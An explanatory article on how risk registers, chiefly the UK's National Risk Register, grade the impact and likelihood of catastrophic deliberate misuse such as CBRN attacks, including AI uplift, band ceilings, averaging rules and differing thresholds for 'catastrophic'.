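# How risk registers rate the impact and likelihood of catastrophic deliberate misuse

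## What a risk register does, and why deliberate misuse is hard to rate

A risk register is a list of the dangers that a government, agency or company thinks it faces. Each entry describes one danger, usually grades it for impact and likelihood, and names whoever is responsible for dealing with it. Organisations keep registers for ordinary problems such as computer failures, and the US standards agency NIST publishes guidance on combining departments' cybersecurity risks into one picture for the whole enterprise. Governments keep them for national emergencies. The British register covers 95 risks, according to the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026). They include pandemics, floods, a national power outage, cyber attacks on the water supply, and attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

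Putting such different risks in one list lets governments compare them, which they want to do for two purposes. The first is planning. Many emergencies lead to the same problems, such as full hospitals and homes without power, so planners can prepare for these without knowing the cause. The Cabinet Office, the department that coordinates the UK government, takes this approach in its *Risk assessment methodology*, written for the 2023 register. It chose risks that would represent the wider range and did not try to include every one.

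The other purpose of a risk register is to guide spending. *Achieving Efficiency Through State and Local Preparedness*, a US presidential order of March 2025, called for a National Risk Register whose figures would inform federal budget priorities as well as state and private investment. The two purposes require different information. Planners stocking emergency hospitals can do much of their work with impact estimates alone, but officials choosing between flood walls and equipment for detecting pathogens also need an idea of likelihood, because either a flood or an outbreak could be ruinous and there may not be enough money to prepare for both.

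### What an entry contains

River flooding is a simple example. The *Fluvial flooding* entry in the 2023 edition of the Cabinet Office's register gives background on how rivers burst their banks and then sets out a scenario, a specific account of how the danger unfolds. After two weeks of rain, a flood strikes a large urban area at night. Water overtops the defences and breaks through the banks. People die, many others need evacuation, and homes and businesses lose electricity and telecoms, possibly for several weeks. The entry adds a milder variant with fewer breaches and a worse one in which surface water also floods already saturated ground. It lists what responders can draw on, including forecasts meant to give at least three days' warning and more than 100 specialist rescue teams, and predicts that the effects would last more than two years.

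The UK calls this kind of account a reasonable worst-case scenario, meaning the worst version of a risk that assessors still find plausible after setting aside highly unlikely variants. Assessors first rate the harm that the flood in this scenario would cause, using an impact scale. The UK's scale runs from 1 (minor) to 5 (catastrophic) and covers deaths, economic cost and several other kinds of damage. They then estimate the chance that the scenario happens at least once in a stated period, which is five years for floods, and place that percentage in one of five likelihood bands.

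The two grades determine the risk's position on a risk matrix, a grid with impact on one axis and likelihood on the other. For example, the UK government guide gives a pandemic from an unknown pathogen a catastrophic impact and a likelihood of 5–25%. A national power outage has the same impact grade but a low likelihood, so the positions of the two risks differ only on the likelihood axis.

A rating therefore applies to a specific scenario rather than to "flooding" in general. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the great urban flood has a 3% chance of happening in five years, while a flood with fewer breaches has a 20% chance and does a tenth of the damage. Both estimates can be right, and they put the same river in different cells of the matrix. A register that combined the damage of the first flood with the likelihood of the second would overstate how likely the first is and how much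 damage the second does.

Estimating the 3% is hard even for floods. England's National Flood Risk Assessment simulates hypothetical floods of many sizes, including very rare and potentially catastrophic ones. The UK government's *Estimating potential economic costs of flooding* explains that flood records and insurance claims cover only a few of the simulated probabilities. In most places the records include no rare floods, so estimates for the largest floods depend on a model. But the model is based on physics and can be checked against some observations, and rainfall does not depend on where engineers have built flood walls.

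### What changes when a person causes the harm

Deliberate misuse is the use of a technology by someone who intends harm. A laboratory worker who takes a pathogen out of the building to infect people has misused it, whereas letting it escape by mistake is an accident. The resulting outbreaks might be identical and could get the same impact rating. Misuse is hard to rate mostly because its likelihood is hard to estimate.

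Deliberate misuse is hard to rate partly because there are few past cases to count. The anthrax letters of 2001, among the best-known biological attacks, killed five people in the United States. Dividing a handful of such cases by the number of years gives a frequency for attacks of that size, but this is poor evidence about an attack that would kill thousands of times as many people. Analysts can still offer a subjective probability, which is a degree of belief based on whatever evidence is available. The US Department of Homeland Security's *Risk Lexicon* (2010) defines the term this way and accepts such estimates for acts of terrorism, which have happened rarely or, in some forms, never.

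Intent is also harder to measure than the level of a river, because people who plan an attack try to hide the plan. Assessors have to judge both what someone wants to do and what that person is able to do, and people often have one without the other. Many microbiologists have dangerous skills but no wish to hurt anyone, and some people who do want to hurt others could not culture a bacterium. Much of the evidence about intent comes from intelligence work that governments keep secret, which also limits what they publish. In the 2023 register, the Cabinet Office grouped some of its most sensitive risks and plotted each group at the average of its members' scores, so an outside reader cannot work out the rating of any single attack from that average.

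Attackers can also change their behaviour in response to protective measures, which is why the DHS glossary classes intentional threats as "adaptive risk". In its example, only one of a row of government buildings has barriers, so attackers may choose a neighbouring building instead. They may also wait, bring more resources, or change the weapon or the route. Such "threat shifting" can delay them and expose them to surveillance, so the barrier may be worth having even if it only diverts them. But threat shifting can also lead them to an attack that is more likely to succeed or would do more damage.

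This makes a register hard to fill in, because a rating can help to change the risk it rates. If a high score for an attack on reservoirs leads a government to guard them, that attack becomes less likely and some other attack may become more likely. The same glossary notes a related problem with estimating how large a risk would be without any safeguards, which analysts sometimes do to see what the safeguards achieve. The method gives a reasonable approximation for natural hazards but a poor one for terrorism, because it leaves out how intelligent adversaries would behave once the safeguards were gone.

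### Technology and the number of possible attackers

The remaining difficulty is that new tools can change who is able to attack within the life of a single register. Most of these tools are dual-use, meaning that they serve both beneficial and harmful ends. In biology, the older case, knowledge of how a virus infects cells helps people design vaccines but could also help someone who wants to cause an outbreak, and no one can publish it only to vaccine designers.

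General-purpose AI is the newer case. Security Management's *New International AI Safety Report Spotlights Emerging Risks* (2026), following the report it covers, defines it as models and systems that can perform a wide range of tasks in different contexts. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) points out that a system that helps a researcher analyse a biological dataset may also lower the barriers to harmful experiments, and one that finds software flaws for defenders may also find them for attackers. The two cases overlap. Harvard's Belfer Center traces the danger to a combination of AI models, biological datasets and biotechnology manufacturing, which are each useful on their own but together can turn a digital design into a physical product. It sees a more modest risk as the most immediate, which is that language models and open biological software help people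 search the literature, reason through protocols and troubleshoot problems.

Uplift is the added ability to cause harm that a tool gives someone, compared with what they could do without it. It depends on the person and on the alternatives available to them. An experienced virologist may learn nothing from a chatbot, but it may help a beginner who already has textbooks and a search engine get past a mistake that would otherwise have ended the attempt. If a tool lets ten times as many people complete the hardest step of an attack, the attack becomes more likely even though nobody's intentions have changed.

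An assessor needs a threat model to judge whose uplift matters and at which step. A threat model describes who might attack, with what means, by which steps and to what effect. Registers often only sketch one. The biological terrorism entry in DHS's *The Strategic National Risk Assessment in Support of PPD 8* (2011) describes a hostile non-state actor who obtains a biological agent, turns it into a weapon and releases it where people are concentrated. This gives the steps and the target but almost no detail about the attacker, who could be an organised group with its own laboratory or a student working alone. An AI model might give the student a great deal of uplift and the group very little.

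### Where the registers came from

The UK government was already assessing emergencies confidentially when it published the first edition of the Cabinet Office's *National Risk Register of Civil Emergencies* (2008), as that year's National Security Strategy had promised. StrategicRISK, a trade magazine for risk managers, reported that an influenza pandemic had the register's highest impact rating. The government at first kept attacks apart from accidents. Its *National Risk Register of Civil Emergencies chapter 3* (2015) showed them on separate matrices and warned that the scales were not directly comparable.

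The 2023 edition put both on one matrix. According to IEMA's *National Risk Register highlights climate and biodiversity crisis as key threats* (2023), it was also the first to follow the structure and content of the classified National Security Risk Assessment. The current edition, the UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), appeared in July 2026 and is also the public version of that assessment.

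AI has no position of its own on the British matrix. The government treats it as a chronic risk, a long-term challenge that it analyses separately from sudden emergencies. Departments must then show how AI affects the emergencies they are responsible for. The UK government guide gives the example of cyber attacks, which AI can automate, speed up and open to less capable people. Any uplift from AI should therefore appear, if at all, as a change in the rating of an attack already on the matrix.

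In the United States, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) led the country's first Strategic National Risk Assessment in 2011. It covered 23 types of event: nine natural, four accidental and ten adversarial. The *Strategic National Risk Assessment Unclassified Documentation of Findings* says that a central goal was to compare attacks numerically with natural and accidental hazards, but this public version leaves out the results for attacks. The DHS overview offers only rough comparisons, within a factor of ten or so. It lists incomplete knowledge of adversaries' intent and capabilities among the sources of uncertainty, and says the method does not model how terrorists change tactics when defences change. No standing register followed. When the 2025 order called for one, the law firm Latham & Watkins observed in *President Trump Issues Executive Order Calling on State and Local Governments*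 (2025) that federal agencies had several separate tools for ranking risks but no single national register.

AI companies approached the problem by looking at the tool that could be misused. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December. Like national registers, these documents are meant to settle which dangers deserve precautions and when, but they cover a few severe harms, such as help with biological weapons, rather than a country's emergencies. They also set capability thresholds, which are stated levels of ability at which the developer commits to added safeguards.

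People who rate catastrophic misuse disagree about how to treat likelihood. Some think attacks and accidents belong on the same matrix, because a government with a single budget has to compare them anyway. Others think assessors should refuse to assign probabilities to attacks, because any figure for a hidden opponent who adapts would look more reliable than it is. A third approach, the closest to the AI companies' practice, rates how severe the harm would be and whether someone has the capability to cause it, and leaves likelihood out. A fourth breaks an attack into steps, from the decision to try it through to the final harm, and assigns a number to each.

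## How impact scales are built and where "catastrophic" begins

Assessors for the British registers grade harm in four steps. They choose which kinds of harm to count, which the government calls dimensions, and set bands for each, such as 9 to 40 deaths. They then score the scenario on every dimension and combine the scores into one grade. A different choice at any step can raise or lower the grade given to the same attack.

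### Dimensions and bands

The UK government's *National Risk Register 2025 edition* (2025) rates impact on seven dimensions: human welfare, behaviour, essential services, the economy, the environment, security and international relations. Most combine several measures. Human welfare, for example, covers deaths, casualties (including mental illness) and the number of people who need evacuation or shelter. Behaviour includes public outrage, and security includes the strain on police, borders and courts.

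The list of impact dimensions has grown since 2015, when the UK government used five, including one for deaths and another for illness or injury. Officials also revise the measures within a dimension after a bad experience. Following Covid-19, the UK government's *National Risk Register 2023 edition* (2023) added an indicator for the government's ability to deliver services and updated the one for disruption to education.

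Two of the counting rules matter for deliberate misuse. Assessors focus mainly on harm inside the UK, so they would score an engineered virus that killed millions abroad mostly on its effects in the UK. They also count only deaths directly attributable to the incident. If an attack fills the hospitals and someone dies waiting for a heart operation, assessors may count that death as disruption to healthcare rather than as a fatality.

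The 2025 edition gives these bands for deaths and economic cost:

| Score | Label | Deaths | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Minor | 1–8 | Millions of pounds |
| 2 | Limited | 9–40 | Tens of millions |
| 3 | Moderate | 41–200 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 | Significant | 201–1,000 | Billions |
| 5 | Catastrophic | More than 1,000 | Tens of billions |

The July 2026 edition of the UK's National Risk Register appears to keep the 2025 impact limits. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* describes a new entry, a cyber attack on data centres, which the government rates "moderate". The magazine gives the limits of that grade as 200 deaths, 400 casualties and a cost in the hundreds of millions of pounds, the same as the 2025 limits for band 3.

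Each ceiling for deaths is five times the one below it: 8, 40, 200, 1,000. This makes the scale logarithmic, meaning that equal steps represent equal ratios rather than equal amounts. The government uses one because it has to show very large differences on a single chart. With five equal bands of 200 deaths each, a rail crash that killed 10 people and a fire that killed 150 would get the same score, and most of the accidents in the register would fall in the bottom band. Wide bands also suit rough estimates, because an assessor who cannot tell whether an attack would kill 300 people or 600 can still place it in band 4.

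Likelihood on the British matrix also rises about fivefold with each column, so a one-band increase in impact can offset a one-column drop in likelihood. For example, a 10% chance of 100 deaths and a 2% chance of 500 deaths both come to ten expected deaths, but the second scenario is one band higher for impact and one column lower for likelihood.

Cost bands, however, rise tenfold. At the top of band 1, eight deaths get the same score as a loss of £10 million, or £1.25 million per death. At the top of band 4, 1,000 deaths get the same score as a loss of £10 billion, or £10 million per death. The implied value of a life doubles with each band. An assessor who treats a 4 for deaths and a 4 for cost as equally bad is using one of these values, although nobody in government proposes them as the value of a life.

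Comparing deaths with harms that nobody can count is even harder. Sam Hilton, a research affiliate at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, told a House of Lords inquiry into risk planning in *Written evidence (RSK0092)* that he could not see how officials ensured that a score of 5 for human welfare was as bad as a 5 for security. He added that combining logarithmic scores requires care.

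### A health agency with a higher ceiling

The UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA) published its own register, the *Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA)*, in June 2026. It takes most of its method from the national register, including the reasonable worst-case scenario and the five grades. But its bands for deaths are 0–40, 41–200, 201–1,000, 1,001–5,000 and 5,001 or more. The agency merged the national register's two lowest bands and added one at the top. An outbreak that killed 3,000 people would therefore score 5 for deaths in the national register and 4 in the agency's.

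UKHSA explains the change by its focus on health. For an agency that manages epidemics, distinguishing 2,000 deaths from 20,000 is much more useful than distinguishing five from 30. Its cost bands match the national ones. Where the same hazard appears in both registers, the agency uses the same scenario, so any difference in the final grade comes from the measures and bands. It describes these differences as small.

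The agency has not yet used the higher ceiling to rate deliberate misuse, because none of its 21 main scenarios is an attack. It also left out "disease X", which the national register does rate. Disease X is the World Health Organization's name for a hypothetical new pathogen that could cause a serious international outbreak. The agency judged its method unsuitable for an entirely hypothetical threat, though it expects that such a disease would resemble one of the scenarios it did assess.

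### One grade from several scores

Assessors who have scored every dimension still need a rule for turning the scores into one grade. They can take the average, or they can let the worst score decide. The choice can reverse the order of two risks, as this example with invented scores shows:

| Dimension | Biological attack | Long power failure |
|---|---|---|
| Human welfare | 5 | 4 |
| Behaviour | 5 | 4 |
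| Essential services | 2 | 4 |
| Economy | 3 | 4 |
| Environment | 0 | 2 |
| Security | 3 | 4 |
| International relations | 3 | 3 |
| **Average** | **3.0** | **3.6** |
| **Worst score** | **5** | **4** |

The power failure ranks higher if assessors average the scores, because it does serious damage almost everywhere, but the attack ranks higher if they use only the worst score, because it kills more people.

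Averaging is especially unsuitable for biological weapons because they kill people without damaging bridges, cables or rivers, so several dimensions may stay near zero however many people die. With seven dimensions of equal weight, human welfare can add at most five-sevenths of a point to the average. The worst-score rule, by contrast, ignores every dimension except the worst, so an attack that was catastrophic in all seven would get the same grade as one that was catastrophic in only one.

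The UK government has moved from averaging impact scores towards giving the most weight to the worst. In 2015 it took the mean of its five scores. Its 2025 edition gives no formula for how assessors combine the seven scores into one. In the 2026 guide, the government describes impact as "driven by the most severe consequences" across the dimensions, which leaves room for some adjustment but rules out a plain average. UKHSA, by contrast, combines and averages its measures, so the two British registers of 2026 differ in how much a top score counts. They also differ in where the top band for deaths begins.

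Under the newer rule, the UK government raised the failure of drinking water supplies to grade 5 in 2026 after further analysis of its effects on essential services, without needing to find that more than 1,000 people would die. A grade is therefore not a forecast of deaths. A cyber attack can be rated "moderate" because of the disruption it causes, even if it kills nobody.

A risk can also move on the matrix because the assessment method has changed. The Cabinet Office's *2019 National Security Risk Assessment* (2023), an internal document made public through the Covid-19 inquiry, warned that pandemic influenza, storms and heavy snow had all moved since the previous assessments, but that the risks had not necessarily changed, because officials had improved the method in between.

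### The missing upper bands

The top band for deaths has no upper limit. It is easy to work out what the scale would look like if the government had continued it. With fivefold steps, the ceiling of band *n* is 8 × 5^(*n*−1) deaths:

| Band | Deaths |
|---|---|
| 5 | 1,001–5,000 |
| 6 | 5,001–25,000 |
| 7 | 25,001–125,000 |
| 8 | 125,001–625,000 |
| 9 | 625,001–3,125,000 |
| 10 | 3,125,001–15,625,000 |
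| 11 | 15,625,001–78,125,000 |

The pandemic scenario in the 2023 register assumes that half the population falls ill and 2.5% of those people die. In a country of about 67 million, that is about 840,000 deaths, which would fall in band 9 if the scale continued past band 5. On the actual scale, the scenario is in band 5 with an attack that kills 1,001 people, although its death toll is more than 800 times as large. The UK would never need a band above 11, because band 11 would include the death of everyone in the country.

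Because of the ceiling, the grade barely depends on the assumptions behind it. If half the population caught a disease, it would need to kill only about three in every 100,000 people infected to pass 1,000 deaths and score 5. A disease that killed one in ten would cause about 3.4 million deaths and belong in band 10, but it would also score 5. An assessor could therefore misjudge how deadly a pathogen is by a factor of several thousand without changing its grade.

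The ceiling also hides the possibility that harm has been underestimated. UKHSA draws arrows on its matrix to show how far a grade might be wrong, and an arrow covers two bands when confidence is low. Because there is no band above 5, the arrow for a scenario in that band can only show that the harm might be smaller than assessed, although for a novel engineered pathogen the more worrying possibility is that it might be much larger.

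The published grade for CBRN attacks has the same problem. Larger-scale attacks are one of the groups that the government plots at an average, and that average is in band 5. Since 5 is the maximum score, nearly all the attacks in the group must score at or close to it. The public can tell that these attacks are very bad, but not whether the worst of them would kill 2,000 people or two million.

#### Why planners can live with the ceiling

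The best defence of the scale is that emergency planners use planning assumptions rather than the grade. These state the largest version of each consequence that the country should be ready for. The Cabinet Office illustrated this with made-up figures for mass casualties: 50 from public disorder, 200 from an industrial accident, 400 from a terrorist attack and 1,000 from a flood. The planning assumption is therefore 1,000 casualties, whatever the cause. Hospital planners take this number from the scenario itself, so it does not matter to them that the impact scale stops at 5.

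The grade instead marks out the risks that need the centre of government. According to the UK government's *UK COVID-19 Inquiry Response* (2025), each catastrophic risk has central operational plans that divide the work between the Cabinet Office and the department in charge. A sixth or ninth band might add nothing here, as the Cabinet Office would already be involved. The Cabinet Office also wrote in 2019 that a risk's position or colour on the matrix should not by itself dictate strategy.

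This is a reasonable defence of using the scale to raise an alarm. It is less convincing as an argument that the response is the same above some level. Hospitals and undertakers could cope with 1,001 deaths, with help from neighbouring regions. But 840,000 deaths is more than the UK has from all causes in an ordinary year, and a government facing that many would have to consider closing schools and workplaces for months.

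#### Why others object

The defence is weakest when a government uses the register to decide what to spend on prevention. Suppose two attacks each have a 5% chance of happening, and a programme could halve the chance of either one. Using it against an attack that would kill 1,001 people would prevent about 25 expected deaths, while using it against one that would kill 840,000 would prevent 21,000. The two attacks would share a cell of the matrix both before and after the programme.

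Hilton made a similar complaint to the Lords inquiry. He reckoned that Covid-19, with more than 100,000 deaths, had already reached band 7 or 8 of an extended scale, and that the financial crisis of 2008–09 could reasonably go in band 7 for cost. Two such events had therefore happened within about two decades. He accepted that the government was not ignoring risks of this size, but argued that capping the scale at 5 understated their magnitude and made it harder for policymakers to prepare.

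Extra bands would not have prevented the best-known British mistake, though. Before Covid-19, as Hilton also pointed out, the public register put the toll from an emerging infectious disease at up to 100 deaths. That is band 3 of the existing scale, which has two higher bands, so the mistake was in the choice of scenario. Hilton suspected that officials chose worst cases partly by what it seemed fair to ask the government to prepare for. He cited the influenza scenario, which reflected what was "reasonable for the NHS to plan for". If he was right, the impact grade reflects how much preparation officials consider reasonable as well as how severe the threat is.

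In its *Response to the National Risk Register 2023* (2023), the think tank Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) found a trace of the same habit in the newer pandemic scenario. It noted that the 2.5% death rate came from a 2011 influenza strategy, and that the government's modelling advisers had said in 2018 that a higher rate was possible. CLTR wanted assessors to consider what is feasible in future as well as what has happened in the past. This matters more for engineered pathogens than for natural ones, because someone trying to make a disease deadlier has no reason to stop at 2.5%.

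*Three lines of defence*, the philosopher Toby Ord's evidence to the same inquiry, concerns existential catastrophes, which would destroy a country's future as well as its present. The UK could not recover from even one, so the loss includes everyone who would have lived later. A scale that counts deaths over the course of an emergency leaves these people out, however many bands it has. Ord wanted a senior official responsible for extreme risks, with an office to support the role and an independent institute to audit the work.

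More bands would therefore help officials compare the worst risks with one another, but only if the scenarios were large enough to need them. Printing the estimated death toll next to the grade would provide much of the same benefit, and the government already publishes such an estimate for a pandemic. It is less likely to publish one for attacks, because an attacker might learn from it which weapon officials fear most.

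### Where laws and companies draw the line

Outside the registers, "catastrophic" can mean something much smaller or much larger. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, covers the most capable AI models. It sets the threshold at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must also occur in one of a few ways, such as a model giving expert-level help with a CBRN weapon. New York's legislature passed its RAISE Act in June 2025 with a threshold of 100 people for "critical harm". Later amendments brought the act close to California's law.

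OpenAI sets a far higher threshold. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, harm is "severe" if thousands of people die or are gravely injured, or if the economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. Researchers on global catastrophic risk set the threshold higher still. In their introduction to *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković declined to fix an exact boundary, but said that an event with 10,000 deaths would not qualify and one with 10 million would.

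The last column of this table shows where each death toll would fall on the British scale, extended where necessary:

| Source | Term | People harmed | Cost | UK band for that many deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Catastrophic risk | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | 3 |
| RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 | Critical harm | At least 100 killed or seriously injured | At least $1 billion | 3 |
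| UK government | Catastrophic | More than 1,000 killed | Tens of billions of pounds | 5 |
| Hilton | Extreme risk | Thousands killed or tens of thousands harmed | No figure | 5 or higher |
| OpenAI | Severe harm | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars | 5 or higher |
| UKHSA | Catastrophic | More than 5,000 killed | Tens of billions of pounds | 6 |
| Bostrom and Ćirković | Global catastrophe | 10 million killed is enough | $10 trillion is enough | 10 |

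Much of the spread in these thresholds comes from the texts' different purposes. California's definition determines which dangers large AI developers must cover in their published safety plans, and a legislature that wants early warning has reason to set a low threshold. OpenAI uses its definition to help choose which model abilities to track and guard against, and a high threshold keeps that list short. Bostrom and Ćirković were defining a field of study and needed to separate it from ordinary disaster research.

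The differences are large enough to cause confusion when people from these fields talk to each other. Suppose someone used an AI model's expert-level advice to make a nerve agent and killed 60 people with it. The attack would meet the legal test for a catastrophe in California. British assessors would score the deaths as moderate, and the attack would fall well short of OpenAI's threshold for severe harm.

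## The case for rating attacks and accidents on one matrix

The same Treasury pays to prevent risks as different as nerve agent attacks, river floods and power grid failures. Officials who divide the money between them are comparing these risks, whether or not they write the comparison down. The case for one matrix is that it puts the comparison in writing, with stated percentages, so other people can check and correct it, which they cannot do when ministers compare the risks in their heads.

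The UK government's *National Risk Register* (2023) scores attacks and accidents on the same five-point scale "to allow like-for-like comparison between risks". The government intends this comparison for contingency planning rather than budgeting. Its 2026 guide adds that a consistent approach helps emergency planners and businesses to prioritise. The astronomer Lord Rees made the argument about money in the House of Lords' *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report) Debate* (2023), saying that resources for precautions are limited, so the country needs a more rigorous assessment of which scenarios are most probable.

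The 2015 register had separate matrices with no common scale, so an official could not tell from it whether a chemical attack deserved more attention than a severe storm. The 2025 matrix puts medium-scale CBRN attacks in the same cell as storms, volcanic eruptions and cyber attacks on infrastructure. That placement may be wrong, but it is specific enough to dispute. People outside government do use the matrix to compare risks across categories. ITPro, for example, headlined an article on the 2023 edition *Threat of cyber attacks to national security compared to that of chemical weapons*.

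### How assessors turn intent into a percentage

Departments produce the likelihood and impact figures. According to an internal description of the process released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, then the Cabinet Office's emergency planning unit, sent each department a spreadsheet to fill in for an agreed scenario. Expert groups, including one on CBRN risks and one on security, then reviewed the figures.

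Departments estimate the likelihood of accidents and natural hazards from data, models and expert analysis. For attacks, assessors judge whether a person or group intends to carry one out, whether they are capable of it, and how vulnerable the target is. They then combine the three judgements into one percentage.

The published method does not include a formula for combining intent, capability and vulnerability, but multiplication is the natural choice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 10% chance that some group will try to release a nerve agent in a railway station within two years, a 30% chance that such a group could make enough of it, and a 50% chance that it would then get past the station's security. The chance of a successful attack is 0.10 × 0.30 × 0.50, or 1.5%. If the group had no chance of making the agent, the result would be zero, however determined the group was.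 If assessors instead scored each factor from 1 to 5 and took the average, maximum intent, minimum capability and maximum vulnerability would give 3.7, so they would rate the attack as fairly likely even though the group could not carry it out.

Assessors express likelihood with the help of the PHIA yardstick, a list of phrases that British intelligence analysts use, each tied to a range of percentages. The initials stand for Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, the official responsible for standards of analysis. The yardstick lines up with the register's bands like this:

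| Likelihood score | Chance within the period | Yardstick phrase |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | More than 25% | Five phrases, from "unlikely" (25–35%) to "almost certain" (95–100%) |
| 4 | 5–25% | "Highly unlikely" |
| 3 | 1–5% | "Remote chance" (0–5%) |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | "Remote chance" (0–5%) |
| 1 | Less than 0.2% | "Remote chance" (0–5%) |

The two scales match poorly at low probabilities. Five of the yardstick's seven phrases fall in the register's top band, while a single phrase covers the bottom three. An analyst who reports a "remote chance" of an attack could mean 4% or 0.1%, which are two columns apart on the matrix. Catastrophic attacks belong in this range, so assessors need a more precise estimate than the yardstick provides. The government does not explain how they arrive at one.

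The phrases can also mislead readers about more likely risks. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the 2026 register describes a 5–25% chance of a cyber attack on data centres as "highly unlikely", but the government's guide labels the same band "High" when discussing pandemics. Both labels make sense, because a 10% chance is low to an intelligence analyst but high in a register where nearly every risk is improbable.

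#### How sure the assessors are

Assessors also rate their confidence in each score. They consider the quality of the evidence, the assumptions behind the analysis and outside events that might change the result. The government then draws lines from the dot on each risk's page to show how far off the score might be.

These lines can be long. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the 2026 register puts the likelihood of a digital outage anywhere from 1% to more than 25%, and its impact anywhere from moderate to catastrophic. That range covers nine of the matrix's 25 cells, but the main matrix shows the risk only as a number in one cell.

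Further analysis can greatly change the impact rating of even a familiar risk. The government rated the loss of drinking water "minor", the lowest level, in both 2023 and 2025, then raised it to "catastrophic", the highest, in 2026. A rating for an attack that nobody has ever carried out deserves at least as much caution as the rating for a water failure.

Outside experts are supposed to catch such errors. The government lists five tasks for them, including identifying areas of uncertainty and resolving inconsistencies in how departments score impact. The list does not include resolving inconsistencies in likelihood scores, although an attack's likelihood is harder to score correctly than its impact.

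### Two years for attacks, five years for accidents

The likelihood percentages cover five years for accidents and natural hazards but only two for attacks, and the government plots both on the same axis.

This makes attacks look less likely than they are in comparison with accidents. If the chance of an attack stays the same from year to year, and *p* is its chance over two years, then its chance over five years is 1 − (1 − *p*)^2.5. The bands convert as follows:

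| Chance over two years | Chance over five years |
|---|---|
| Less than 0.2% | Less than 0.5% |
| 0.2–1% | 0.5–2.5% |
| 1–5% | 2.5–12% |
| 5–25% | 12–51% |

An attack with a two-year chance of 3% has a five-year chance of about 7%, which would put it one column to the right. Any other attack in the 1–5% column with a two-year chance above roughly 2% would also move.

In 2025, larger-scale CBRN attacks were in the same cell of the matrix as a national power outage. If the attack had a 3% chance of happening within two years and the outage had a 3% chance within five, the chance in any one year would be about 1.5% for the attack and about 0.6% for the outage. A planner who trusted the matrix would treat them as equally likely, although the attack would be two and a half times as likely in any one year.

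The difference dates from the 2023 edition, when the government extended the period for accidents to five years because it could assess them with confidence that far ahead. It kept two years for attacks because malicious threats can change much faster. This is a good reason not to forecast attacks five years ahead, but it does not justify plotting the two periods on one axis. Officials can easily convert a five-year estimate for a flood into a two-year one, so the government could use two years for both without forecasting attacks any further ahead.

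Lord Rees had the opposite worry, that two years was too short for any risk that was growing. He said the threats from engineered pandemics and massive cyber attacks were surely rising year on year, and suggested planning perhaps 20 years ahead. Suppose the chance of an engineered pandemic is 1% over the next two years and doubles every two years after that. The chance of at least one within ten years would be about 28%, compared with 5% if the risk never rose. Today's register would show 1% in either case. An official deciding whether to build a vaccine factory, which might take five years to open, has to assume something about the risk after year two, even though nobody knows the doubling time and a 20-year forecast of terrorists' intentions would be little more than a guess.

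### Larger-scale CBRN attacks in three editions

The government sorts its CBRN scenarios into three groups by size and publishes one matrix position for each group, though the scenarios vary a great deal. The Cabinet Office's *Smaller scale CBRN attacks* lists toxic chemicals released indoors and outdoors, contaminated food or water, biological agents used against a few people or spread widely, scattered radioactive material, and a nuclear event.

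The UK has never had a large-scale deliberate CBRN attack, so assessors have no past cases to count. The Cabinet Office cites two smaller attacks. Alexander Litvinenko died of polonium poisoning in London in 2006. In 2018, attackers used the nerve agent Novichok against Sergei Skripal and his daughter in Salisbury, and Dawn Sturgess later died as a result. Litvinenko and Skripal were both former Russian agents, so neither case helps much in estimating the chance that someone will try to kill thousands of strangers.

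The three groups have had these positions:

| Edition | Larger-scale | Medium-scale | Smaller-scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Catastrophic, 1–5% | Moderate, 5–25% | Limited, 5–25% |
| 2025 | Catastrophic, 1–5% | Moderate, 5–25% | Limited, 5–25% |
| 2026 (apparent) | Catastrophic, below 1% | Significant, 1–5% | Limited, 5–25% |

The groups kept their positions on the matrix between the first two editions, but their identifying numbers changed. Larger-scale attacks were number 9 in 2023 and number 7 in the UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025). Number 7 had previously meant smaller-scale attacks, so anyone tracking that number across the two matrices would wrongly think that a limited risk had become catastrophic.

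The 2026 row comes from the small matrix in the government's guide, assuming that the three groups kept their 2025 numbers. Larger-scale attacks appear there to the left of the national power outage, though the two previously shared a cell. The outage lies between these attacks and a pandemic, which is at 5–25%, so the attacks must be below 1%. Medium-scale attacks also seem to have moved up one row for impact and left one column for likelihood.

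The guide does not explain either move. It says in general terms that further evidence has strengthened several assessments of state and terrorist risks, and that the edition reflects changes in the risks, in the government's understanding of them and in its efforts to prevent them. Any of these could have moved the CBRN groups. For example, a new detector at the ports might have made an attack harder, or analysts might have decided that the old figure had been too high.

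The apparent fall is surprising given security officials' public statements. The House of Lords National Resilience Committee's *Are we ready?* (2026), published four months after the register, cites a warning from the director of MI5, the domestic security service, that AI is "supercharging" a range of dangers, including cyber attacks and efforts to develop biological weapons. Both assessments can be right, because biological attacks are only part of the group and the others may have become less likely, but checking this would require access to the classified scores.

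### What the averages conceal

Averaging the scores within each CBRN group protects secrets, but it produces a number that is easy to misread.

Suppose a group contains a chemical attack with a 10% chance and a biological attack with a 0.5% chance. Their likelihood scores are 4 and 2, which average 3, so the group appears in the 1–5% band. Neither attack is in that band, and the chance that at least one of them happens is about 10%, which is also outside it.

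The gap widens as a group grows. If ten independent attacks each had a 3% chance, the average would still put the group in the 1–5% band, but the chance of at least one attack would be about 26%, which is in the top likelihood band. The 26% is the relevant figure for a hospital deciding whether to train staff in decontamination, because many of the ten attacks require the same skills. A reader who takes the group's position on the matrix as the chance of "a CBRN attack" will therefore underestimate that chance.

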